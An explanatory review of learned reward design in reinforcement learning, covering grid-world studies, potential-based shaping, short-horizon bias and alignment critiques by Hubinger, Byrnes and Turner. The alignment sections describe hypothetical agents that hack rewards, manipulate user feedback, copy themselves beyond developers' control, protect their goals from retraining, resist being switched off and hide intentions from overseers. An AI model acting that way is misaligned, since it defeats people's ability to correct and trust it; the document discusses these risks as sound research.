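A ranking that sounds reasonable can still lead to a bad policy, because a learner adds up rewards over time. An agent that stands at the water and drinks at every step earns 0.3 per step. Suppose it instead walks to food in the opposite corner of the 4×4 grid, nine moves away, and doesn't get thirsty on the way. It earns 2.7 on the walk. It then eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns, and earns 8.65 (nine steps at 1.0 and a last one at −0.35). It loses 9 on the thirsty walk back and earns 0.3 for the next drink. The trip earns 2.65 over 29 steps, while staying at the water would have earned 8.7. Most trips also go worse than this, since thirst returns before the agent reaches the food about 61% of the time. The optimal policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever, which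 earns a true return of zero.

Most participants (83%) talked about rewards as grades for individual states, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to stay at the water, but their own reward gave 0.5 for exactly that state. This reward was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but not when they were in opposite corners.

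People designed these rewards by trial and error, without an automatic outer loop. A search that compared thousands of rewards over long lifetimes would probably have rejected the one that led an agent to drink forever, since that agent would score nothing. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an automatic search picks an invalid reward, but it shows that people who adjust a reward while watching the true score can easily finish with one that fails in a harder layout.

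A quick look at the four numbers would not have caught either participant's reward. For their larger experiments, Booth and colleagues excluded a reward only if it gave at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for each of the two states without hunger. Both participants' rewards pass that filter because they give more for being neither hungry nor thirsty than for being hungry but not thirsty. Running value iteration with food and water in opposite corners catches both.

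### Searching only among policy-preserving rewards

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, builds a much stricter filter into the search. In this setting a teacher already knows the environment and its optimal policies, and wants a reward that helps someone else learn the task, such as a player of an educational game. The method, which Devidze first published with three colleagues in 2021, has four steps:

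1. For each state, compute how much worse each wrong action is than the best one under the true reward, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.
2. Admit a new reward only if the best actions still beat every wrong action in that state, by at least the smallest of those gaps.
3. Rate each admitted reward by its informativeness, meaning how clearly the best action stands out to an agent that looks only a few steps ahead. The rating combines several look-ahead distances.
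4. Choose the reward with the highest rating that uses nonzero values in only a limited number of states, so that a person can read it.

Every optimal policy of the resulting reward is also optimal for the true reward, although the new reward may rule out some policies that were equally good. The designer chooses the reward by its informativeness instead of its score, so the choice doesn't depend on a training budget. However, the designer doesn't test how fast a real learner improves when making this choice. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla partly address this by choosing a new reward in every round to suit the learner's current policy, and the designer can keep the constraint on optimal policies throughout.

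The teacher has to know the solution before the search starts, which rules the method out for most tasks people want an agent to solve. A designer without the solution can still search over potentials, since any potential leaves the best policy unchanged. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a two-level search for robot rewards that uses recorded demonstrations to find both the formula for a potential and the numbers in it. The potential can also depend on a memory of past events, and the proof covers that case. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes potentials that come from a model trained on images and text. The designer can keep improving such a potential during training, because the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time.

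The guarantee weakens when a search only approximates the potential-based form. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an outer loop to learn an addition to the reward that trains a language model. The main reward comes from a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The proof of invariance assumes that the addition has exactly the potential-based form, but training only penalizes departures from it, so some error remains. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step that always favors the same behavior adds up to a full point. The proof sketch also treats the term left over at the end of an answer as independent of the policy. The policy decides which answer it finishes with, so this holds only if all finished answers have the same potential. Even an exact potential would preserve only the optimum of the preference model,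 including that model's errors about what people prefer.

### What a limited learner gains

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues object that preserving the best policy does little for an agent that will never reach it. Their argument starts from Wiewiora's (2003) result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A Q-learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives only the true reward but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. Singh and colleagues point out that the effect of these different starting values fades with further learning.

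In the version of the Boxes world where no food appears for the first 10,000 steps, a potential-based reward for opening boxes could get the agent to play with them early on. But the agent would gradually learn that playing brought no net reward, and it might stop before the food arrived. The reward found by search continued to favor half-open boxes throughout the agent's lifetime.

The Foraging world strengthens the objection. The agent there plans perfectly, but with a faulty model. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem applies to that model as it does to the real world, so adding a potential-based reward leaves the agent's plan unchanged, and the agent stays stuck. Only a reward that permanently changes the agent's preferences can get it unstuck, as the novelty bonus did.

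Potential-based shaping does better against limited foresight. An agent that plans three steps ahead adds up the three-step sum from the proof, so the shaping in effect gives it an estimate of how good the position where its plan ends is. If the estimate is exact and the model is correct, even one step of foresight is enough. Chess programs have long used estimates of this kind. Sorg compared such estimates with searched rewards in several environments, including the board game Othello, and the searched rewards did better. Sorg's explanation is that designers usually derive shaping rewards from the task, without considering the particular agent's weaknesses.

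Potential-based shaping can also hurt performance during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes settings in which it did so substantially, even though it left the optimal policies unchanged. An agent that follows a bad potential recovers with enough training, but a fixed budget may run out first.

The objection is convincing for agents whose limits are permanent. But it doesn't show that the unrestricted search is safe, since the Foraging reward works by changing the optimal policy and could mislead a better agent. For an agent that only needs more time, the restriction slows learning somewhat but removes a risk that grows as the agent improves. The case for the restriction therefore depends largely on whether the designer expects the learner to stay limited.

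### New situations

The potential-based form also offers some protection when the environment changes. The proof does not depend on how likely an action is to lead to a given state, so the added reward preserves the optimal policies in any environment with the same states. Devidze's constraint holds only in the environment that the teacher has solved.

All of this establishes claim (b), about a perfect learner, but not claim (c), about an actual agent in a situation it never trained in. In the world where thirst no longer interferes with eating, an agent that trained with a potential for not being thirsty has no lasting reason to visit the water. If it keeps learning, it should eventually stop going, but if its policy is fixed after training, it may keep walking to the water before every meal. An agent that trained on only the designer's own points might do the same, because it also learned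 in a world where it had to drink before it could eat.

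## The case that a good score does not show what the learner pursues

An agent that keeps walking to the water after thirst has stopped mattering is repeating what worked in training rather than maximizing its reward. So even if a reward has the right optimal policy and the agent earns a high true return in every world the search sampled, the designer may still not know what the agent will do elsewhere. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, object to the scoring method mainly for this reason.

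### Two steps from the designer's goal to the agent's

The outer loop uses true return to select a learned reward, and the inner loop trains an agent on that reward. The outer loop may select a reward that favors something other than true return, or the agent may learn a goal other than earning the learned reward.

The score measures only the combined result of both steps in the sampled worlds, so a fault in one step can hide a fault in the other. In the Foraging maze, a reward that weighs novelty far above eating scored well because it offset a mistake in the agent's model of the world. An outer loop selects for such combinations, but the two faults may stop offsetting each other when the world or the agent changes.

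The distinction between the two steps owes much to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. A neural network can become one if training teaches it to plan. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" from the Greek for "below"). Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, rather than something a person wrote down.

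The outer alignment problem is the gap between what the programmers want and the objective they train on. The inner alignment problem is the gap between that objective and the network's own. When a search has produced the reward, the outer problem is whether the learned reward matches the designer's goal, and the inner problem is whether the agent's goal matches the learned reward.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets 1 point for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same return, and measuring that return more precisely cannot distinguish them. They behave differently only when the doors are blue and the maze contains other red objects, and the agent may then navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

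A designer could put blue doors in some of the scored mazes, and this is a good argument for scoring rewards across many different worlds. But variety has another effect, according to Hubinger and colleagues. In their toy model, an environment has $N$ variants that each need a completely different policy. Training has a total optimization power $P$, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. It can spend $f(x)$ of this on building an agent that does $x$ bits of searching for itself in whichever variant it meets, and it divides the rest among all the variants. The power applied to each variant is then

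$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$ (invented values). With $N$ variants, the best number of bits of searching for the agent to do itself is $x = N/2$, up to a limit of 10. That is 1 bit with 2 variants and 5 bits with 10, and with 20 or more, all of training should go into the agent's ability to plan. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications. But if the model is right about the direction of the effect, varied scoring rules out some wrong goals while making it more likely that the agent has a goal at all and can pursue it skillfully in worlds the search never sampled.

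None of this applies to the smallest systems. On their account, a table with a separate entry for every situation can never be a mesa-optimizer, so the Q-learning agent in the Hungry-Thirsty world has only a learned response to each situation. For large networks, they wrote that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

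### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) applies both worries to Silver and Sutton's proposal that user feedback should keep adjusting an agent's reward. He agrees with them that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but denies that their method would make it do what people want.

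He warns that he may have the proposal wrong, but he understands it as putting a small learning system inside the reward. Users press something like a "good" or "bad" button, and the small system responds by changing the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, such as body mass index or company profits. The main agent then trains on the weighted total.

Byrnes first asks what a very capable agent would do to maximize any one of these totals. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, the agent could force the user to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. An agent maximizing Spanish exam results over five years could bribe the examiners, or make copies of itself to gather money that might help. Adding the user's feedback to the total gives the agent a reason to manipulate the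 feedback. Byrnes concludes that every setting of the 100 weights is dangerous (he calls the set a "100-dimensional snake pit"), so a clever way of choosing among them does not help.

The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the premise is a claim about every reward in the set, and he supports it with a handful of examples. Silver and Sutton also describe a neural network that takes in all of the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, which is richer than 100 weights. A larger set might contain a safe reward, but the search would still have to identify it. Scores can reveal the paint-shaker trick only if the agents in the search are capable enough to find it. With weaker agents, a dangerous reward and a safe one could score the same.

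The snake-pit argument is also an objection to an assumption behind the "never worse" guarantee, that the true reward is among the candidates. Byrnes challenges anyone to write source code for a reward that amounts to "support human well-being", and offers to explain how an agent could exploit it. This is a strong objection to using the method for assistants with open-ended goals, but a weak one for an Atari game, where the designer's goal is the on-screen score.

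He next considers an agent with a good reward. Many agents choose plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, such as the table in Q-learning. The reward arrives only after the agent acts, so the agent has to rely on the value function's estimate for any plan it hasn't tried, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose an agent expects 5 points from a familiar plan and 8 from a new one, but the new plan really earns −20. With a learning rate of 0.1, one attempt lowers the estimate from 8 to 5.2. The new plan still looks better, so the agent tries it again, and the estimate falls to 2.68. The agent then returns to the familiar plan, having lost 40 points.

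The loss doesn't matter in a video game, but Byrnes points out that a later update comes too late if the agent's new plan is to copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, or to rewrite its own reward. This argument is sound within limits, which he states in the discussion under the post. An agent that never stops learning is seldom in unfamiliar situations for long, because each new experience corrects its estimate. The exceptions are irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids.

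His example of avoidance is the many people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce high reward in the brain, but their learned values count against taking it, and they act on those values. Some people even change their own reward system to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes medication that makes drinking unpleasant. The mismatch between reward and values is welcome in these cases, but an agent that protected its current goals from its reward in this way would be a serious problem for someone trying to control it through that reward.

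These steps are in some tension, because the snake-pit examples involve an agent that learns to maximize its reward too well, while the argument about value functions involves an agent whose goals differ from its reward. The flaw in the reward and the agent's departure from it could in principle cancel. Byrnes thinks this unlikely and says that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it. An outer loop that scores true return does give a reason to expect it, but only under the conditions it scores.

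### What longer training changes, according to Byrnes

A few months later, Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, treated the two errors as opposite ends of one scale. He imagines a future agent with two learning processes. One learns how the world works, and the other, which he calls sculpting, adjusts the agent's desires to fit the reward. The longer sculpting runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward, and the more the agent exploits the reward's flaws. If sculpting stops early, the agent's desires match the reward only roughly and may lead to unintended behavior in a new situation.

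On this view, scoring after a fixed training budget tests the agent at one point on the scale, and a good score there doesn't show which error more training would bring out. Stopping at the right moment works in ordinary machine learning because a model often learns the general pattern before it starts to memorize noise, but Byrnes doubts that desires develop in this order. An agent that people reward for honesty may learn "don't get caught misleading anyone" before "don't mislead anyone", because people's annoyance follows directly from catching it. In that case there is no early period when the agent has the right goal.

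An agent's goals may also stop changing before training ends. A capable agent that wants some future outcome has a reason to keep wanting it, just as someone campaigning for disarmament would refuse a treatment that would make them content with the world as it is. Byrnes calls this a very strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want. Which desires an agent preserves would then depend on what it happened to learn first.

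He looks to human compassion for a better design. He believes that people learn to care about others from those who are physically present, and that the brain largely stops updating this response when nobody is there. Someone who harms a distant stranger and gets away with it therefore doesn't steadily learn that harming strangers is fine. An agent whose reward depends only on visible behavior would learn this, because an undetected offence doesn't lower its reward. One commenter objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without compassion, and that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which an AI can also learn. The history is a difficulty for a theory that relies so heavily on instinct.

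*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, also by Byrnes, lists ways that copying these instincts could fail. For example, the AI might care about the wrong set of beings, or its desire for particular outcomes might crowd out its honesty. Byrnes thinks the right strength for each drive is probably impossible to guess, so designers would have to find it by trial and error in an outer loop. But theory first has to provide a set of rewards that contains some good ones, and the tests will still differ from the real world. An AI that passes the tests because it cares about other AIs could turn out to be indifferent to people.

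### Evolution as an outer loop

Humans are the most familiar evidence that a long search can produce learners with goals other than the one the search selects for. Singh and colleagues built their framework on this comparison. Reproductive success corresponds to true return, an animal's inborn pleasures and pains to the learned reward, and the animal's own learning to the inner loop. They cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. The appeal of exploring also persists without further pairing with food, unlike a preference learned because something predicts food. Singh and colleagues conclude that the pleasure of exploring and playing probably evolved because these behaviors helped ancestors reproduce.

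The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels gave a reason for such indirect desires in *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006). If people were born with a complete and correct understanding of how their actions lead to descendants, a desire for descendants would be enough. Because they lack that understanding, they do better with desires for intermediate things such as food. This fits the conjecture by Sorg and colleagues that only limited agents gain from a separate reward.

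Natural selection scored every generation of people's ancestors on reproduction, but it did not produce people who care about reproduction as such. Hubinger and colleagues observe that people don't value the frequency of their genes in the population, and that some decide not to have children. People pursue food, sex and status, which lead to reproduction less reliably now that contraception and cheap sugar are available.

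Researchers disagree about how much this implies about AI. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, challenges it more directly in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), whose title refers to a predicted moment when an AI's abilities outrun its good behavior. Evolution changes genes, which specify how a brain learns, but what a person learns in life does not pass into their children's genes. Developers normally train a network by adjusting the network itself, which is closer to a person's learning than to natural selection.

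Pope's objection is good against using evolution as a model of ordinary training, but much weaker against a search over rewards. Zheng and colleagues search over many lifetimes and carry over only the reward, which is the feature that Pope says sets evolution apart. Methods that keep one agent and adjust its reward as it trains are less like evolution.

Even then, the analogy with evolution is imperfect in other ways. Early humans had no concept of gene frequency, so they could not have learned to want it, whereas an agent can observe food being eaten or a game being won. Eight billion people are also hardly a failure in evolutionary terms, although birth rates in many countries are now too low to replace the population. The analogy shows that strong selection on a score can leave learners with other goals, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens or how much damage follows.

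### Whether a trained agent pursues reward at all

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent trained by reinforcement will not, by default, come to want reward, though many people on both sides assume it will. Reward is a signal that changes the agent during training by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

In the policy update used by Zheng and colleagues, the sum of rewards only sets how much more likely the preceding actions become. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, and the trained policy computes its actions without it. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reinforce an agent whenever it puts trash in the bin. The agent is responding to the trash and the bin when it does this, so the reinforcement should strengthen its tendency to deal with trash and need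 not make it interested in the button.

Turner's argument weakens the snake-pit examples, because an agent trained on step counts may never care about maximizing the count. But it supports the claim that the learned reward doesn't determine the agent's goal. It also gives a designer less information, since checking the reward no longer reveals what an agent would do even at its best. The argument applies less well to an agent that plans by adding up predicted rewards, because that agent does use reward, or an estimate of it, to choose its actions.

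Byrnes accepts part of this in the discussion under his post. He expects agents to want the visible things that tended to come just before reward. An agent that gets a point whenever someone presses a big red button would probably want the button pressed and would take control of it if it could. It wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, although it might get hooked if it ever tried. An agent can therefore be dangerous without wanting reward for its own sake.

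### What the defenders answer

In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, David Silver again answers that people's distress would change the reward before an agent made too many paperclips, this time describing a system whose overall goal is to support people's well-being. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Silver and Sutton concede in their paper that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect the time that real-world trials take to limit how fast such systems could improve.

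Silver's answer assumes that the agent already has the overall goal of supporting well-being, and Byrnes is asking how anyone would give it that goal.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within about a day of the post. His other public remarks mostly question whether the worry is justified. In a September 2025 speech in Shanghai, reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he called fear of AI exaggerated and blamed organizations and people who benefit from stoking it. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that it may be desirable, even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. That view gives less reason to demand that an agent's goals match its designer's, but it doesn't rebut the argument that the method would fail to make them match.

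The best evidence on the defenders' side is ordinary practice. Developers train an agent, see it do something they didn't want, change the reward or the environment, and try again. When an agent in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* collected points by circling while on fire, a developer could respond by rewarding progress along the course. Byrnes agrees that this works and will keep working for some time. He thinks it will stop working when an agent can foresee the developers' corrections and plan around them, and that such an agent would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Because he gives no date or measured level of ability at which this would happen, past successes aren't strong evidence against his view, and the scoring experiments so far haven't produced strong evidence for it.

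A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that developers will have to solve the problem in order to make agents more capable. If agents keep exploiting their rewards, they will write papers that look good and code that doesn't work, and their abilities will stop improving until someone finds a fix. Byrnes replied that a developer could withhold the reward until the result is beyond doubt, for example until the money is in the bank and has passed an audit. An agent able to learn from such rare rewards would become very useful without anyone having settled what it pursues. The commenter objected that relying on people to judge the work gives up much of the benefit of automation. Byrnes has the stronger argument for tasks like making money, where the result is easy to check. He admits that withholding the reward fails for alignment research, because people often accept wrong arguments there, and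 an agent rewarded for convincing them doesn't need to be right.

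## What happens when training runs longer than the scored budget

Byrnes's argument about longer training concerns future agents, but a similar problem appears in a grid world small enough to search exhaustively. In the Fish-or-Bait experiment, Sorg varied the length of the agent's life and searched for the best reward at each length. Over a wide range of lengths, the best reward penalized the agent for eating the food the designer valued most.

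### The Fish-or-Bait experiment

The grid has 36 squares, some blocked by barriers. Worms are always available in the top right corner and fish in the bottom right corner. The agent can move, pick up a worm, or eat, and it can carry one worm at a time. It can eat worms in the worm corner, but in the fish corner it can eat a fish only if it has brought a worm as bait. If it tries to eat on the way, it swallows the bait. The designer gives 1 point for a fish and 0.04 for a worm.

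Fishing earns more per step than eating worms, but it takes much longer to learn. To live on worms, an agent only has to find one corner and stay there, while to fish it has to find the worms, pick one up without eating it, carry it to the fish, and go back for another.

The agent is a Q-learner with the same discount as the one in the Hungry-Thirsty world. Its Q-values start at zero, and it takes a random action 10% of the time. A candidate reward is three numbers between −1 and 1: one for the step after eating a fish, one for the step after eating a worm, and one for all other steps. Sorg tried 39 values for each number, about 59,000 candidates in all, and ran the search for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000. The baseline was the true reward plus whichever constant worked best for each lifetime.

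| Length of life (steps) | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | What the agent eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small and positive | None | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Large and positive | Large penalty | Worms |
| 26,000 to 50,000 | Large penalty | Large and positive | Fish |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In a shorter life, the reward for fish makes no difference. In a life of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best reward penalizes fish to keep the agent away from them. This reverses the designer's ranking of the two foods. From 26,000 steps, life is long enough to make learning to fish worthwhile, and the best reward penalizes worms so that the agent doesn't eat its bait. With the true reward, the agent fishes only in lives of about 40,000 steps or more,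 because the small reward for worms distracts it.

At every length, the best learned reward beat the best version of the true reward, so the "never worse" guarantee held. The margin was small up to 25,000 steps and settled at about 450 points from 40,000 steps onward. If the designer wants food for only 25,000 steps, the reward that penalizes fish is the right choice.

How long the agent must live before fishing becomes worthwhile also depends on its settings. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, it ate its bait by accident more often, and the switch to fishing came at longer lifetimes.

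### What the bait reward costs after its budget ends

Sorg also plotted the running point totals of two agents. The bait agent trained on the reward that was best for a 25,000-step budget, and the fishing agent trained on the one that was best for 26,000 steps. The bait agent soon settled into earning 0.04 points per step. The fishing agent took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, then earned at a higher rate and overtook the bait agent around step 26,000.

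A simple model, which is not Sorg's, gives a rough idea of the gap after that. Suppose the bait agent earns $b$ points per step from the start, while the fishing agent earns nothing for $L = 12{,}000$ steps and $f$ points per step afterwards. Their totals are equal at $T = 26{,}000$ steps, so

$$bT = f(T - L), \qquad \frac{b}{f} = 1 - \frac{L}{T} = 1 - \frac{12{,}000}{26{,}000} \approx 0.54.$$

Eating worms thus pays about 54% of the rate for fishing. After 50,000 steps, the bait agent has earned this fraction of the fishing agent's total:

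$$\frac{50{,}000\,b}{38{,}000\,f} \approx 0.71.$$

With $b = 0.04$, the model gives the following totals:

| Steps | Bait agent | Fishing agent | Bait agent's total as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 600 | 223 | 269% |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 966 | 104% |
| 26,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,823 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 6,537 | 61% |

A reward that is 4% ahead at 25,000 steps is 29% behind at 50,000, and its share keeps falling toward 54%. The totals are probably too high, because they imply a fish about every 13.5 steps, while the shortest round trip takes 12 steps even without barriers and a tenth of the agent's actions are random. Random actions lower both agents' earnings, so the shares are more reliable than the totals.

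The guarantee also fails in the longer run. At 50,000 steps, the best version of the true reward scored about 450 points below the best learned reward. Subtracting this measured gap from the model's total for fishing gives the true reward about 2,370 points, compared with 2,000 for the bait reward. A designer who chose the bait reward at 25,000 steps and then doubled the training would probably have done better with the true reward.

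### Why more training does not repair the reward

The designer's points don't enter the agent's updates, so they can't correct its behavior. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for a worm, −1 for a fish and 0 otherwise (invented values similar to the middle row of the first table). With a discount of 0.99, staying in the worm corner is worth up to 100 in the agent's table. If the agent eats a fish, the entry for that action goes down. More training makes the table more accurate, and an accurate table leads this agent to avoid fish. More exploration wouldn't help, because the agent would find more fish and record each one as a loss.

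An agent that trains on the true reward can also spend a long time eating worms, but at a discount of 0.99, eating a worm at every step is worth at most 4 points, and catching a fish every 14 steps is worth about 7. With enough exploration, the table should come to favor fishing. Like potential-based shaping, the constant that Sorg added to the true reward affects only the agent's early behavior.

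Longer training is not always harmful. In the maze study by Sorg and colleagues, the chosen rewards still did far better than the true reward in runs 20 times as long, because they offset the agent's permanent limits. The bait reward suits an agent with too little time, a limit that more training removes. A designer who doesn't know which limit a learned reward offsets cannot tell from its score whether the reward's benefit will last.

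### How the outer loop can favor the short run

The search in Fish-or-Bait scored complete lives, so the only error was their length. A gradient-based search for a reward usually measures the reward's effect over only part of the agent's training, to save memory and computation, so a designer who wants good results after a long run may still get a reward that suits a short one.

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this effect with learning rates instead of rewards. The learning rate sets the size of each update to a neural network. In meta-optimization, an outer loop tunes such settings, here to minimize the network's error after a certain number of updates.

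The bias appears in a simplified problem where the error is shaped like a valley, steep in some directions and shallow in others, and every measurement of its slope is noisy. With large steps, the program keeps bouncing between the steep sides but makes progress along the shallow floor. Smaller steps stop the bouncing and reduce the error immediately, but progress along the floor then almost stops. An outer loop that looks one step ahead therefore cuts the learning rate too early. In a version with 1,000 dimensions, the one-step schedule ended with an error of 63.86 after 250 steps, compared with 4.25 for a schedule tuned for all 250 and 42.19 for a tuned constant learning rate.

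Wu and colleagues found the same bias in real networks. They tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, looking ahead 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. After 20,000 training steps, the training loss under the schedule tuned over 100 steps was more than a thousand times the loss under the schedule tuned over 20,000. The gap in misclassified digits was smaller. They made sure the outer loop had enough computation to optimize its target well. Some of their earlier, less thorough searches had got stuck at settings that happened to work, but they warn against relying on this, because a better search would then make training worse.

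The result applies fairly directly to learned rewards. In a basic policy gradient update, the step is proportional to the learning rate times the total reward, so halving the reward network's outputs has the same effect on the reward's part of the update as halving the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues used plain gradient steps of this kind in three of the four grid worlds from the 2020 paper. An outer loop that looks too few updates ahead could therefore choose a reward that makes the agent settle early. The bias requires both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions, but reinforcement learning with neural networks usually involves both.

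Zheng and colleagues traced the effect of the reward through only five policy updates. In their Key-Box world, where the agent must collect a key before it can open any of three boxes, a life lasts 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, with an update every 16 steps. That allows as many as 31,000 updates. For the rest of the life, they rely on their estimate of the true return still to come, the lifetime value function $V$, which depends on the agent's history $\tau$ so far. The outer loop scores each stretch of $n$ steps by

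$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n}),$$

where $r$ is the true reward. Because $V$ gives credit for exploration that pays off later, the learned reward brought about near-optimal exploration in Key-Box.

Two features still favor the near future. $V$ only estimates return up to the end of a life of the usual length, so the score doesn't measure what happens later. The outer loop also uses a discount of 0.99 per step, which gives true return 500 steps away less than 1% of the weight of immediate return. In Fish-or-Bait, a change that starts the agent on 12,000 steps of learning to fish would get almost no credit for the fish at the end. With this discount, the method might well choose worms even if every life lasted 50,000 steps.

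### Learned update rules on runs of other lengths

In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested learned update rules, which change how an agent learns from its reward, on training runs of many lengths. One such rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a neural network that takes in the rewards and the probabilities of the agent's actions, and outputs targets that the agent is updated toward.

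The original rule doesn't take into account how long training will last. Jackson and colleagues gave it two more inputs, the fraction of training already completed, $n/N$, and the logarithm of the total length $N$. They trained it on many grid worlds with runs of different lengths. Their outer loop used evolution strategies, which make random changes to the rule, train agents for a complete life with each version, and move the rule toward the versions whose agents had higher final returns. This method doesn't need to trace effects through the updates, so it can score a life of any length, but it has to run every life in full.

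On grid worlds that the rule had not trained on, the time-aware version ended with a higher return than the original at every training length tested. In one task with sparse rewards, it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps the original needed. In long runs, its agents explored for longer and did worse at first than in short runs, but finished with a higher return. The original rule reduced exploration on the same schedule regardless of run length, so it couldn't suit both short and long runs.

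The search method mattered as much as the extra inputs. When Jackson and colleagues trained the time-aware rule with truncated gradients, it earned less at every training length and didn't consistently adapt to that length. This suggests that telling a rule how much training time remains does little if the outer loop looks only a few updates ahead. It doesn't show that Zheng and colleagues' method would fail in the same way, because their lifetime value function is meant to account for later updates.

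Jackson and colleagues trained a second time-aware rule on a single simple video game with runs of 10 million steps, then used it on simulated robots for 50 million. Across a wide range of tasks, it beat both the version without the time input and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is encouraging, but in every case the rule received the correct total length. The rule discourages exploration near the end of a run, and if training continued past the end, the fraction $n/N$ would exceed 1, which never happened in training. An update rule also still takes the true reward as an input, so it is less likely than a learned reward to direct the agent toward something the designer didn't want.

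### Recent studies that train longer on a chosen reward

More direct evidence comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which starts from a flawed reward and uses human feedback to learn a correction that is added to it. The paper addresses the same question about budgets, though its method has no outer loop that scores true return. After learning the correction, the researchers froze the repaired reward and trained new agents on it from scratch, for more steps than they had used to learn it. The repaired rewards broadly held up, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task the agent's performance deteriorated when training ran substantially longer. The paper therefore advises training a new agent for the same number of steps as the repair took. This is sensible for a single training run, but a designer whose agent keeps learning after release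 can't do it.

Some researchers choose a reward using short runs to save computation. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for small grid-world puzzles. In one, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained an agent on each draft for 500 episodes, reported the results to the language model, and let it revise the draft up to three times. They then trained a new agent on the final version for 3,000 episodes, six times as long.

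On the larger DoorKey grid, the revised rewards raised the success rate from 2.3% with the true reward alone to 97.6%. On a puzzle called KeyCorridor, the rate was 86.7%, compared with 31.2% for a reward that the language model wrote in one attempt. Short tests can lead to rewards that work in longer runs, at least on puzzles with a clear sequence of subgoals. The tests explain only part of the gain, because the prompts also listed common mistakes, and that list alone recovered much of it. In a simple navigation task with lava, the revised rewards averaged 54.4%, compared with 64.4% for the true reward, although the results varied widely between runs.

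Wang and colleagues check for agents that have stopped improving only after 1,000 test episodes, so the check never runs in a standard test of 500. A reward that helps at first and then leaves the agent stuck could therefore pass. If no draft reward reaches the target success rate, the language model revises the reward once more after the last test, and the full training run uses that revision without testing it first.

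### Scoring at longer budgets

The simplest remedy is to score every candidate again at the new budget, which restores the guarantee there. In Fish-or-Bait, this would replace the bait reward with the fishing reward. The compute required grows in proportion to the length of the run. Rescoring only the candidates that did best in short runs would take less, but it could fail badly here. In the model, the fishing reward earns only 37% as much as the bait reward at 15,000 steps, and with about 59,000 candidates, variations on the bait reward could fill the whole shortlist. Running just the current winner and the true reward at 50,000 steps would also take less compute and would probably be enough to detect the problem, though it wouldn't find the best reward.

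Using the final score instead of the lifetime score also helps. Once the agent has learned to fish, it earns more per step than an agent eating worms, so the fishing reward would rank higher on final score soon after 12,000 steps, instead of at 26,000 on lifetime score. But the fishing reward can't rank higher on any score if the budget ends before any agent has learned to fish.

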